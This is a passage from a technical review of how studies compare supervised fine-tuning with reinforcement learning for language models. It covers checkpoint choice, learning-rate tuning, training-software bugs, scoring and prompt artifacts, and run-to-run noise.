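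The researchers also picked the best SFT checkpoint by its OOD score, which favours SFT. The results are consistent with RL recovering most of what SFT lost, but they don't rule out that RL does slightly better than SFT ever did.

A recovered score also doesn't necessarily mean a recovered ability, because the RL model may solve different hands than the early checkpoint did. A simple check would be to compare the hands each one solved. Jin and colleagues looked at the weights instead. They split each weight matrix into directions and the strength with which the matrix stretches its input along each one. Fine-tuning hardly changed the strengths. When they gave Llama's RL model the SFT model's directions, its OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. The RL stage's changes to the directions therefore affect the score, but this doesn't show that they reverse SFT's changes.

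### The same RL stage from different checkpoints

In the later paper, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Jin, Luan and colleagues started RL from many SFT checkpoints instead of one. The table shows part of their Qwen sweep, which used GRPO on the same card game.

| SFT checkpoint | Accuracy under the training rule before RL | OOD accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
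| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 300 | 32.1% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

RL raised OOD accuracy by 5.6 points when it started from checkpoint 800 and lowered it by 9.4 points when it started from checkpoint 1,300, so a study that used a single checkpoint could have found either a gain or a loss. Few of these changes are convincing individually on 234 hands, but the pattern across the full sweep is consistent. RL raised accuracy from all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it from the three earlier and five later ones. The highest score after RL, 19.67%, equals the highest score SFT reached alone.

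Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to RL needing a mix of successes and failures. In a similar sweep with Llama and PPO, RL recovered OOD accuracy only where the SFT model succeeded on roughly 40% to 80% of training-rule hands. The Qwen results don't fit that range, since RL helped at success rates of 32% to 35% and did harm at 61% to 68%. The explanation may still be right, because an average success rate can include many hands that the model always solves and many that it never solves, and GRPO skips both kinds. In that case, the average is a poor guide to when an RL stage will work.

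A repeat of the two stages in mathematics used SFT on the public Open-R1 reasoning data, then RL on the DAPO problems. The OOD score averaged six benchmarks of general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and rose to 54.6 after RL. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and recovered only to 43.6. In both cases, the best "SFT checkpoint" was the base model before any SFT, so SFT only lowered the average.

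The average also doesn't show that some scores rose above the base model's. After RL, the larger model scored 71.4 on MMLU-Pro, against 67.1 for the base model, but only 52.3 on instruction following, against 61.4. Its mathematics score, averaged over repeated attempts, rose by 1.3 points during SFT and another 5.4 during RL. So in this experiment RL partly restored old abilities and added new mathematical ability.

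Skipping SFT produced a much worse result. After 400 steps of GRPO directly from the 7-billion-parameter base model, the safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 33.9% to 15.2%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and 15.2% suggests that many responses had no readable answer. Hou and colleagues also ran GRPO directly from Qwen2.5-7B, and their general-reasoning average rose by 10 points, so the collapse probably has more to do with this run than with RL in general.

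### Choosing the starting model

A study of what an RL stage adds after SFT needs a third arm that continues SFT from the same checkpoint, with as much further compute as the RL arm gets. Otherwise, the study can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of more training. The comparison should also include early SFT checkpoints, provided that the researchers use validation problems to choose among them. Jin and colleagues reproduced the best-known finding in the field, by Chu and colleagues, that SFT memorises and RL generalises, then showed that it depends on comparing RL with the final SFT checkpoint. On all three of their tasks, some earlier SFT checkpoint had higher OOD accuracy than the final RL model.

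Starting both arms from an untuned base model gives the cleanest comparison of SFT with RL, but the result may apply only to models that can already do some of the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes that several striking findings about RL depend on this prior ability, which it measures by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries, its pass@8 is below 1%, so a GRPO group of eight would almost never contain a correct solution, and SFT on written solutions has an obvious advantage. Reporting the starting model's pass@k shows whether the RL arm had many correct responses to reinforce.

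### Unequal tuning

Even when both methods start from the same model, one can lose because its settings were poorly chosen. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning solutions at two learning rates.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| 5×10⁻⁵, one epoch | 44.3% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 28.7% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
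| 10⁻⁵, two epochs | 39.0% | 69.4% | 41.6% |

A researcher who trained for one epoch at the lower rate would conclude that SFT on mathematics damages general knowledge, but using the higher rate or adding a second epoch would lead to the opposite conclusion. Instruction following got worse in every run, though least at the higher rate.

Other experiments favour low rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compared models at the same SFT loss and found that those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), higher rates improved Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the new task but substantially reduced it elsewhere. Part of the disagreement comes from the stopping rule. A model trained at a low rate has learned less after one epoch, but a comparison at equal loss lets it train for longer. The stopping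 rule can't be the whole explanation, since the two-epoch run above nearly caught up on AIME but still followed instructions much worse than the high-rate run.

A low default learning rate is not a safe choice. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that a small fixed rate, which earlier work had recommended to limit forgetting, severely reduced performance on the new task. The best rate depends on the model, the data and the test, so each method needs its own search. Chaudhry, for example, used 27 runs to tune the RFT baseline.

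### Two software faults

A careful search over settings doesn't help if the training program computes the wrong update. Several papers on mathematical reasoning proposed methods that mix SFT and RL in a single stage, and reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two bugs in widely used training software, which had weakened the SFT baselines.

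The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training models across many processors. A batch of training examples often doesn't fit into a processor's memory, so DeepSpeed splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each and adds them up before the optimiser updates the model. To save more memory, developers can run the optimiser on the computer's main processor instead of the graphics processor, which is called CPU offloading. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the program in this mode copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the main processor and dropped the rest.

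Suppose a batch of 64 examples is split into eight micro-batches. The optimiser should receive the average of eight gradients, but it receives only the first, already divided by eight. Each update then depends on 8 examples instead of 64. If the program reshuffles the data before each epoch, an example has a one-in-eight chance of contributing to an update in each epoch. After three epochs, about two thirds of the examples have never influenced the model.

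Training doesn't crash and the loss still goes down, because the gradient from eight examples points roughly the right way. But the gradient's norm, or overall size, is too small. In this example it would be one eighth of its correct value if all eight gradients were identical, and about a third if they were mostly noise. Common optimisers such as AdamW largely compensate for a constant change in gradient size, so the noisier updates and the unused examples probably did more harm than the small norm.

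The fault entered DeepSpeed through *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which corrected an earlier mistake in how the program added up gradients. Someone pointed out the new problem in a comment on that change, but the code stayed the same until Limozin submitted a correction. A later fix, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, dealt with a related fault in which the program kept only the last gradient.

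The other fault was in OpenRLHF, a fine-tuning program that can run on top of DeepSpeed. It affected how the program combined losses from batches of different lengths. Suppose that one processor has a batch with 100 response tokens and an average loss of 2.0, and another has a batch with 900 tokens and an average loss of 1.0. OpenRLHF averaged the two batch means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The average over all tokens is

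(100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.1

In the faulty version, a token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. Giving more weight to tokens in short responses can be a deliberate choice, but here the weights also depend on which responses happened to share a processor. The corrected version sums the losses of all tokens across processors and divides by the total number of tokens.

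Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of each fault on SFT with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| SFT run | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Software as shipped | 48.3 |
| Loss corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimiser corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| Independent framework (verl) | 53.8 |

Correcting the optimiser alone recovers 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The close agreement with verl, which has its own SFT implementation, is good evidence that no other large fault remains, since two separately written programs are unlikely to have the same one.

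Poor settings lowered scores almost as much. The SFT baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed methods, used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did. With the SRFT paper's settings, SFT scored 48.3 instead of 53.8. This matches the faulty software's score by coincidence, but someone who saw only the final number could not have told the two causes apart.

### Why only the baselines suffered

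The faults were in general-purpose SFT software, and the mixed methods had their own training code, so the faults lowered only the SFT baselines and enlarged the reported advantage of the mixed methods. A fault in both arms might have left their ranking unchanged. The paper on LUFFY, another mixed method, ran its SFT baseline in OpenRLHF, and the ReLIFT paper used LLaMA-Factory, which also relies on DeepSpeed. The paper on a fourth method, Prefix-RFT, took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper, so both papers' findings relied on the same faulty results. For ReLIFT and a fifth method, HPT, Limozin and colleagues could not fully verify the SFT set-up and assumed that it had the same problem.

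With a corrected SFT stage, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on mathematics with the Qwen model, 3.8 points above the best mixed method. By the study's own accounting, the full run, with 500 RL steps, used roughly 14 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs across both stages, about twice the 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. A short version with only 50 RL steps is therefore the fairer comparison. It used 3.63 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and still led the best mixed method by 2.4 points. On tests outside mathematics, however, SRFT scored higher than the full SFT-then-RL run, 62.5 to 59.9.

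With Llama-3.1-8B the lead was 22.2 points, but the starting model matters more here than the faults do. The mixed methods started from a model that rarely solved the problems, and training reward never passed 30% in the two that the researchers tracked. RL after the SFT stage started at a reward of around 60%. Corrected SFT alone averaged 33.9, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method.

The winning pipeline uses both SFT and RL, so these results don't compare the two directly. But effects of 5.7 points from the fault and 5.5 from the learning rate are large enough to create or reverse many of the differences that papers attribute to the training method. The DeepSpeed fault affects only runs that combine CPU offloading with several micro-batches per update, so a paper that used the library isn't necessarily affected. The fault could also affect an RL arm with that configuration, which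 would make SFT look better than it should.

### Checks before a comparison

Researchers can catch most of these problems with little effort. To test gradient accumulation, they can process the same small batch whole and then in micro-batches, with dropout and other randomness switched off. The gradients, including their norms, should agree apart from rounding. Running the batch on one processor and then on several would reveal a loss that depends on how the program divides the data. The DeepSpeed correction used a similar check, comparing gradient norms with offloading, without it, and under PyTorch's own system for distributed training.

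Tests for specific faults catch only the ones someone has thought of. Repeating the SFT baseline in an independent framework can catch others, and this usually takes far less compute than another RL run. The two SFT scores should agree to within the normal variation between seeds. A larger difference is a reason to hold off on comparing SFT with RL, though it doesn't show which framework is wrong.

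Researchers can also test the starting model before training and compare its score with the official one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for reasoning and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or standardised evaluations did. In some cases, the model's score after RL was still below the starting model's official score. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, from a starting score of about 49%. A standardised evaluation scored the same starting model at 64%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points.

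That subtraction uses one evaluation for the score before training and another for the score after it. A better evaluation might raise both scores and leave much of the gain intact. Only testing the original and trained models in the same way would show whether it does, and the papers had not released their trained models. Because the evaluations differ, the reported gains may include better formatting or easier answer extraction, which a different prompt could have provided without any training.

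Equal tuning effort is harder to define than a correct gradient. An RL run often takes many times the compute of an SFT run, so researchers must choose between giving both methods the same number of runs and giving them the same total compute. They can defend either choice if they make it in advance, search learning rates on both sides of the best value they find, and publish every run's score. If the best SFT run used the lowest or highest learning rate in the search, the search was too narrow, and the SFT score is only a lower bound on what SFT can do.

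## Do the test prompts or the scoring favour one method?

Test scores can be misleading even when the training runs were fair and correctly implemented. Every test has a prompt that states the task and a scoring rule that turns the response into a number, and either can favour one method. Both the prompt and the scoring rule matter in the best-known comparison of SFT and RL.

### The changed rules behind the slogan

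Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and changed a rule in each at test time. One task was the card game that Jin and colleagues later adopted, with the same change in the value of face cards. In the other, the model followed written directions through city streets, giving its turns as compass directions in training and as relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. Each task had a text version and one with images, and the prompt stated the current rule.

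Both arms started from the same SFT checkpoint and received equal additional compute, one for more SFT and the other for RL with PPO. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of individual steps that were correct in navigation.

| Task | Shared starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
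| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved every score, but most of the gap between the methods arose because SFT's scores fell. In text navigation, that fall accounts for 79.5 points of the 90.5-point gap. Explaining the result therefore mainly requires explaining why SFT made the model worse.

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the images. When the test cards had a different colour, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. The navigation test had only 18 routes, from cities around the world. The starting model completed three (16.7%), the RL model fourteen (77.8%) and the SFT model two (11.1%). RL's improvement is large even for such a small test, but the SFT model completed only one route fewer than the starting model.

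The RL arm needed its SFT warm start. Without it, the model answered card problems with long, unstructured text, in one case a Python program, and the verifier could not find a formula to reward. RL also failed to restore accuracy under the new navigation rule when it started from a heavily overfitted SFT checkpoint. The slogan therefore describes a comparison of further SFT with RL that starts after a suitable amount of SFT.

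### A test that resembles RL training

In the card game, the model had up to five attempts at each hand, and the hand counted as solved if any attempt was correct. After a wrong answer, the verifier reported the failure and the model tried again. The RL arm trained with this procedure, whereas the main SFT arm trained on single correct answers with no failed attempts before them. The test format therefore matched the RL arm's training more closely.

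Chu and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar prompt format explained the gap by running SFT on prompts that included earlier errors and the verifier's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation is inherent in SFT. The experiment is good evidence that the format was not the whole problem, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion, because all the training prompts still used the same rule for face cards.

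The number of attempts also affects how much RL appears to help. With equal compute, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and only 0.48 with one. A rough calculation shows how repeated attempts can widen a gap. If a model solves a hand with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of success within five attempts is

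1 − (1 − p)⁵

If the five attempts were independent, final scores of 15.0% and 3.4% would correspond to 3.2% and 0.7% per attempt, and the gap would shrink from 11.6 points to 2.5. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model can see its earlier failures. Reporting first-attempt accuracy alongside the five-attempt score would separate initial skill from the ability to use feedback.

The choice of navigation metric also affects the comparison. At 45% accuracy per step, a model would complete a ten-step route about 0.03% of the time if its errors were independent. In the rule-change experiment with image-based routes, RL led by 42.5 points on individual steps, but neither method completed more than 1% of routes, so a score for complete routes would have shown almost no difference. Both measures are informative, because per-step accuracy shows partial progress and route completion shows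 whether the model can do the task.

The paper's appendix also includes an example test prompt for the card task that contradicts itself. It lists face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the output format counts them as 10. This may be a mistake only in the figure. If the actual test prompts had the same contradiction, a model that used the old rule was following part of its instructions.

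### Why SFT might stop reading the rule

Lin and colleagues' frozen-prompt hypothesis is that SFT failed on the new rules because its training prompts always stated the same rule. Each prompt is a pair (c, s), where c is the rule and s is the particular hand or puzzle. If c is identical in every training example, a policy that uses c can assign each target the same probability as a policy that ignores c. The two policies then have equal SFT loss, so SFT does not favour the one that uses the rule.

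They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban models trained on 3,981 positions from small one-box puzzles, each paired with a correct move (up, down, left or right). The test prompts renamed the moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols and explained the new names. The puzzles were no harder, so a model that could follow the instructions should have done equally well.

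During SFT, accuracy with the new names usually rose briefly and then collapsed to nearly zero. To find out why, the researchers measured whether each response was valid under the new instructions. A Sokoban move was valid if it used one of the permitted names, even if it was a bad move. A card answer was valid if it used the new values for face cards and gave a legal formula, even if the result wasn't 24. For any test that accepts only valid answers,

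success rate = share of valid answers × success rate among valid answers

The share of valid answers started high and fell quickly during training, which suggests that the models stopped following the instructions. This drop doesn't show that they could still solve the puzzles. A model that gives no valid answers might be choosing the right moves but naming them wrongly, or it might have lost the ability to solve the puzzles.

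### Showing one rule and scoring by another

Lin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a "fake environment", in which the prompt states the new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. If a Sokoban prompt tells the model to write 1 for "up" and the model writes "Up", the ordinary test marks the move wrong, while the fake environment carries it out. A model that can still play but keeps using the old names should do well only in the fake environment.

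Results from Sokoban and the card game are strong evidence that the SFT models kept their skill and ignored the changed instruction. In Sokoban, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the training names, none with new names, and 93% in the fake environment. Llama's scores were 92%, zero and 90%. In the card game, Llama scored 71% under the training rule, zero when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment.

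Qwen's card-game results don't fit the pattern. Qwen solved 61% of hands under the training rule, 23% when face cards counted as 5, and only 1% in the fake environment. Some other problem must have reduced its accuracy, because it had not simply continued to apply the old values.

The hypothesis also leaves open why a model trained with RL would keep using the rule in the prompt. If the rule is fixed during training, a model that ignores it earns the same reward as one that uses it, so RL encourages using the rule no more than SFT does. RL may preserve this behaviour because the starting model already uses the rule when it produces correct responses, and RL reinforces those responses.

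If so, keeping an SFT model close to its base should also help. Lin and colleagues tried this by penalising either KL divergence or changes in the parameters. With the strongest parameter penalty, Llama's average success with renamed Sokoban moves rose from zero to 59%, but its success with the training names fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, the same penalty reduced accuracy under the training rule from 71% to 15%. Staying close to the base model can preserve instruction following, but the model may learn considerably less from training. The KL results are harder to use because the Sokoban table lists identical scores for both models in all eight columns at two of the three penalty strengths, which is probably a copying error.

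### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

A more direct remedy is to vary the rule during training, so that a model has to read it to predict the target. For each Sokoban example, the researchers named the four moves with random words and explained them in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also trained models, with and without varied prompts, on chain-of-thought demonstrations, which include the reasoning before an answer.

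The table gives success rates in per cent, first for Qwen and then for Llama. The column for renamed moves shows the average across the three sets of new names.

| Training | Sokoban, training names | Sokoban, renamed moves | Cards, training rule | Cards, face cards = 5 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98, 92 | 0, 0 | 61, 71 | 23, 0 | 6, 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91, 91 | 88, 88 | 78, 82 | 71, 64 | 7, 6 |
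| SFT on reasoning | 100, 99 | 58, 32 | 95, 96 | 90, 91 | 86, 86 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100, 99 | 98, 96 | 96, 97 | 93, 93 | 89, 89 |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 90, 43 | 67, 19 | 93, 92 | 80, 87 | 80, 76 |

In Sokoban, varied prompts almost eliminated the problem even when the training data contained no reasoning. The models no longer used the old names, so their scores in the fake environment fell to zero, as the hypothesis predicts.

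On the card rule that Chu and colleagues used, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7% and Llama's from zero to 6%. Reasoning demonstrations without varied prompts raised both to 86%. This rule change also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, so it tests more than whether the model reads the rule. Lin and colleagues say that prompt diversity resolves the failures in the earlier paper, but their table supports this only when SFT also includes reasoning.

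Training on reasoning also helped on harder Sokoban puzzles, which had larger grids, two boxes or both. Varied prompts taught Qwen to follow new instructions but did not by themselves make it better at planning. Its average success on these puzzles was 39% after SFT on answers, 32% after SFT on answers with varied prompts, 46% after SFT on reasoning and 57% after SFT on reasoning with varied prompts.

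### Is the comparison with RL fair?

SFT with reasoning and varied prompts beat RL on every ordinary test except one. Llama solved 37% of five-card hands after RL and 23% after this form of SFT. These results show that SFT can generalise well on tasks where it previously failed, but they are weaker evidence that it generalises better than RL.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RL on each task, then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones as reasoning demonstrations. As in Hou and colleagues' experiments, the best SFT data depended on an earlier RL run, this time on a different model. An SFT arm trained on filtered responses from the pre-RL Qwen3-8B would show how much that run contributed.

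The paper also reports no RL arm with varied prompts, which gave the strongest SFT arm an advantage. The closer comparison is between RL and SFT on reasoning with fixed prompts, and there neither method was consistently better. In the card game, SFT did better on most tests. With renamed Sokoban moves, Qwen scored 67% after RL and 58% after SFT, while Llama scored 19% after RL and 32% after SFT. But Llama's RL run reached only 43% with the training names, so its low score with new names partly reflects a failure to learn the task.

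RL also began with ten steps of SFT on the reasoning demonstrations. Comparing RL with SFT on bare answers therefore changes both the training method and the use of reasoning. Reasoning alone reduced Qwen's success in the fake Sokoban environment from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 90% to 32%, perhaps because writing out the steps leads a model to restate the rule. Reasoning could also explain some of RL's apparent resistance to frozen prompts.

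Lin and colleagues selected each arm's best checkpoint by its average test score, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. They also tested only two tasks, both with short answers and explicit rules that researchers can easily rewrite. Varying the instructions for open-ended writing or general advice would be harder. A fair comparison should use the same range of training prompts for both methods and keep some wordings and rules only for the final test.

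### A score too low to be ignorance

Even with suitable prompts, a scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unusual. This may have happened on MMLU-Pro in the study by Hou and colleagues. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%, but the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1%, well below chance.

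Like the low GPQA score in Jin and colleagues' experiment, this result is far enough below chance to suggest unreadable answers. The scoring program probably could not find an answer in most responses and marked them wrong. If the answers it could read were no better than guesses, only about 11% of responses could have been readable. If they were as accurate as the RL model was overall, the share would be about 2%.

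This is an inference from the scores, because Hou and colleagues do not discuss why the scores fall below chance. They report using the test program's default chat template. During RL, they asked the model to put its final answer in a box. SFT on similar solutions may have made the model do this habitually, and the MMLU-Pro program may not have recognised the format. The model's responses may also have reached a length limit. Its saved responses would show which of these happened, if either did.

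The problem has a large effect on the average. MMLU-Pro+, a related test, shows the same pattern. The table compares the published average with the average of the ten other tests, calculated from the paper's individual scores. All the SFT datasets have one response per problem.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of all 12 tests | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
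| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, GRPO model's responses | 19.4 | 13.8 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% GRPO model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 15.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, 10% GRPO model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's responses | 1.1 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Without the two tests, RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's text falls from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the best mixture falls from 3.7 points to about 0.25. The advantage of training on the GRPO model's text also becomes less clear, because the mixture with 90% Qwen3-14B text now scores slightly higher than the GRPO model's text alone.

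Leaving out tests after seeing their scores is a poor way to establish a new ranking, and the two omitted here may also reflect real differences in knowledge. But the calculation shows that much of the reported gap depends on tests where the scoring looks unreliable.

It also affects the finding that more responses per problem improve SFT. Using the full set of rollouts from the GRPO model raised the twelve-test average from 38.7 to 43.7. Raising only the MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ scores to the RL model's level would account for 3.7 of those 5.0 points. The paper lists only averages for the larger datasets, so readers can't check which tests improved.

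A researcher can detect this problem by reporting how often the program extracted an answer in each arm. A second extraction program, or a person reading a random sample of responses without knowing which arm produced them, can recover answers that the first program missed. Accuracy among extracted answers is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't replace the main score, because a model may use the expected format more often on easier questions.

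### Templates and length limits

Answer extraction partly depends on the chat template, the fixed text and markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A base model may not have been trained on the template, while SFT or RL can teach it to respond to that template. If researchers train the two arms with different templates but test with only one, the result favours the arm trained on that template. Researchers should train both arms with the same template where possible. Otherwise, they can test each model with both templates and report all the scores. Also testing with a new wording shows whether a model depends on the exact prompt from training.

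Length limits can favour RL for a similar reason. A rollout that hits the limit during RL usually earns no reward, because it has no final answer, so training discourages responses that don't fit. SFT on another model's solutions doesn't discourage them in this way. Suppose an SFT model would solve 60% of problems without a limit, but a third of those solutions are too long. It will score 40% and lose to an RL model that solves 50% within the limit. Its lower score correctly measures performance at that length but is weak evidence about which model can solve more problems.

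To control for this, researchers can use the same generous length limit for both arms and report how many responses reach it. Reporting scores at several limits is even better, because it shows whether the ranking changes as the limit rises. If some responses are unfinished, a researcher can calculate one score that counts them all as wrong and another that counts them all as right, as Chaudhry did to bound the effect of truncation. For a developer with a strict limit on response length, the score at that limit still matters most.

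### Greedy answers, samples and repeated attempts

Researchers must also decide how to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which can hide differences in confidence. Sampling draws a token according to its probability, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution.

Sampling may lower an SFT model's score more than an RL model's if RL has concentrated the model's probability on fewer responses. For example, on a question with a one-token answer, an SFT model might give the correct token a probability of 0.60 and an RL model might give it 0.95. Both models would answer correctly every time with greedy decoding, but their success rates would be 60% and 95% with sampling at temperature 1. A study should therefore either report results for both kinds of decoding or tune the temperature separately for each arm on validation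 problems.

Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse the ranking. Suppose an RL model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while an SFT model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The RL model leads 50% to 30% with one attempt. If four independent attempts are allowed and one success is enough, the RL model still scores 50%, but the SFT model's expected score rises to about 76%.

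| Measure | RL model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 30% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 50% | 94% |

The RL model is the better choice for someone who needs one reliable answer, and the SFT model is better for someone with a verifier and enough compute for eight attempts. A comparison should use the same number of attempts for both models, include the single-attempt score, and distinguish the best of several attempts from their average. Hou and colleagues averaged 32 attempts on AIME 2024, which has few problems. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of success on one attempt and doesn't reward a model for a single lucky answer.

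### When the base model's score is too low

A poorly tested base model can make any kind of training look beneficial. Chandak and colleagues checked seven RL papers for low starting scores, including work on training with a single example and on rewards based on a model's own confidence, with no external check of its answers. The LessWrong version of their post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, lists ways to raise a score without training, such as better formatting and answer extraction, sampling at the recommended temperature, and showing the model a few worked examples.

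An error in the base model's score can reverse claims about whether SFT or RL helped or harmed the model. It does not by itself change the gap between the two methods if both start from the same model, because both have the same starting score. Suppose the model scores 40% after SFT and 50% after RL. If the base score is 30%, both methods appear to have helped. If the base model scores 45% with a better prompt, SFT appears to have done harm and RL's gain shrinks from 20 points to 5. Testing the trained models with the better prompt too could change these conclusions.

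Researchers therefore need to test the base model as carefully as the trained ones. Besides checking its official score, they can try several prompts on validation problems, then test every model with both its best prompt and a common one. To find out how much of a gain comes from formatting, they can add an arm that is rewarded for any readable answer, correct or not, as Chaudhry did. If this arm improves as much as the ordinary RL arm, the test provides no evidence that rewarding correct answers taught the model anything more.

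## Is the gap larger than the variation between identical runs?

Even with suitable prompts and reliable scoring, training the same model twice with the same data and settings usually produces two different scores. A gap between one SFT run and one RL run may therefore be no larger than the gap between two runs of either method. Chance affects the comparison in four places.

| Source of noise | What varies | What reduces it |
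|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which questions the test happens to contain | More questions |
| Sampling at evaluation | Which tokens the model draws when it answers | More attempts per question |
| Training seed | Starting values of new parameters, the order of the data and, in RL, the rollouts | More training runs |
| Hardware and software | Rounding, the order of calculations and the program that runs the model | The same machines and programs for every arm |

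Fixing the seed doesn't make training fully repeatable. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) names GPU optimisation and the network's internal layers as further sources of randomness.

### What an error bar over test items covers

The usual error bar treats the trained model as fixed and estimates how much its score would change on other questions of the same kind. Suppose an arm has R training runs, and each answers the same n questions K times. Leaving aside hardware and any tendency of particular runs to do well on particular questions, the variance of the arm's average score is roughly

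T²/R + Q²/n + S²/(R × n × K)

where T is the standard deviation between training runs, Q the standard deviation between the questions' success rates, and S the typical standard deviation between attempts at one question. Adding questions shrinks the last two terms and leaves the first unchanged.

For example, a model that answers 76% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the questions and sampling. If T, the standard deviation between training runs, is 4.4 points, the full standard error with only one training run is 4.6 points. Using 10,000 questions would reduce it only to 4.4. No calculation based on a single trained model's answers can show how much a second run would differ.

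### Testing the same model twenty times

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured sampling noise by testing nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, and AMC 2023, where each of the 40 questions is worth 2.5.

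The figure of 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst runs, not a standard deviation. If a model's answers to 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which occurs when it has an even chance of getting each question right. No standard deviation in the paper's main results table exceeds 9.0. Even a standard deviation of 5 is a serious problem for studies that test each model once, because two evaluations of the same model would differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time.

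Averaging ten evaluations reduces a standard deviation of 6 points to 1.9, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small tests. Averaging makes the score on those 30 questions more precise, but it can't show how the model would do on 30 others.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME 2024, scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Sampling probably accounts for some of this, since scores from five identical clusters would typically span about 4.4 points if each averaged ten evaluations with a standard deviation of 6 points. Changing the evaluation program left one model's score at 26.6% and moved another's from 22.2% to 17.7%, but with three evaluations per program, chance could explain that difference too. Testing both arms on the same machines with the same program is easy and removes most of the concern.

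### Reported gains under a common evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published RL and SFT models using the same program for all of them, with suitable prompts and with settings tuned for each model. The table shows some of their results as the mean and standard deviation of ten evaluations.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
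| OpenRS2 | RL from the model above | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| DeepScaleR | RL from the same model | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
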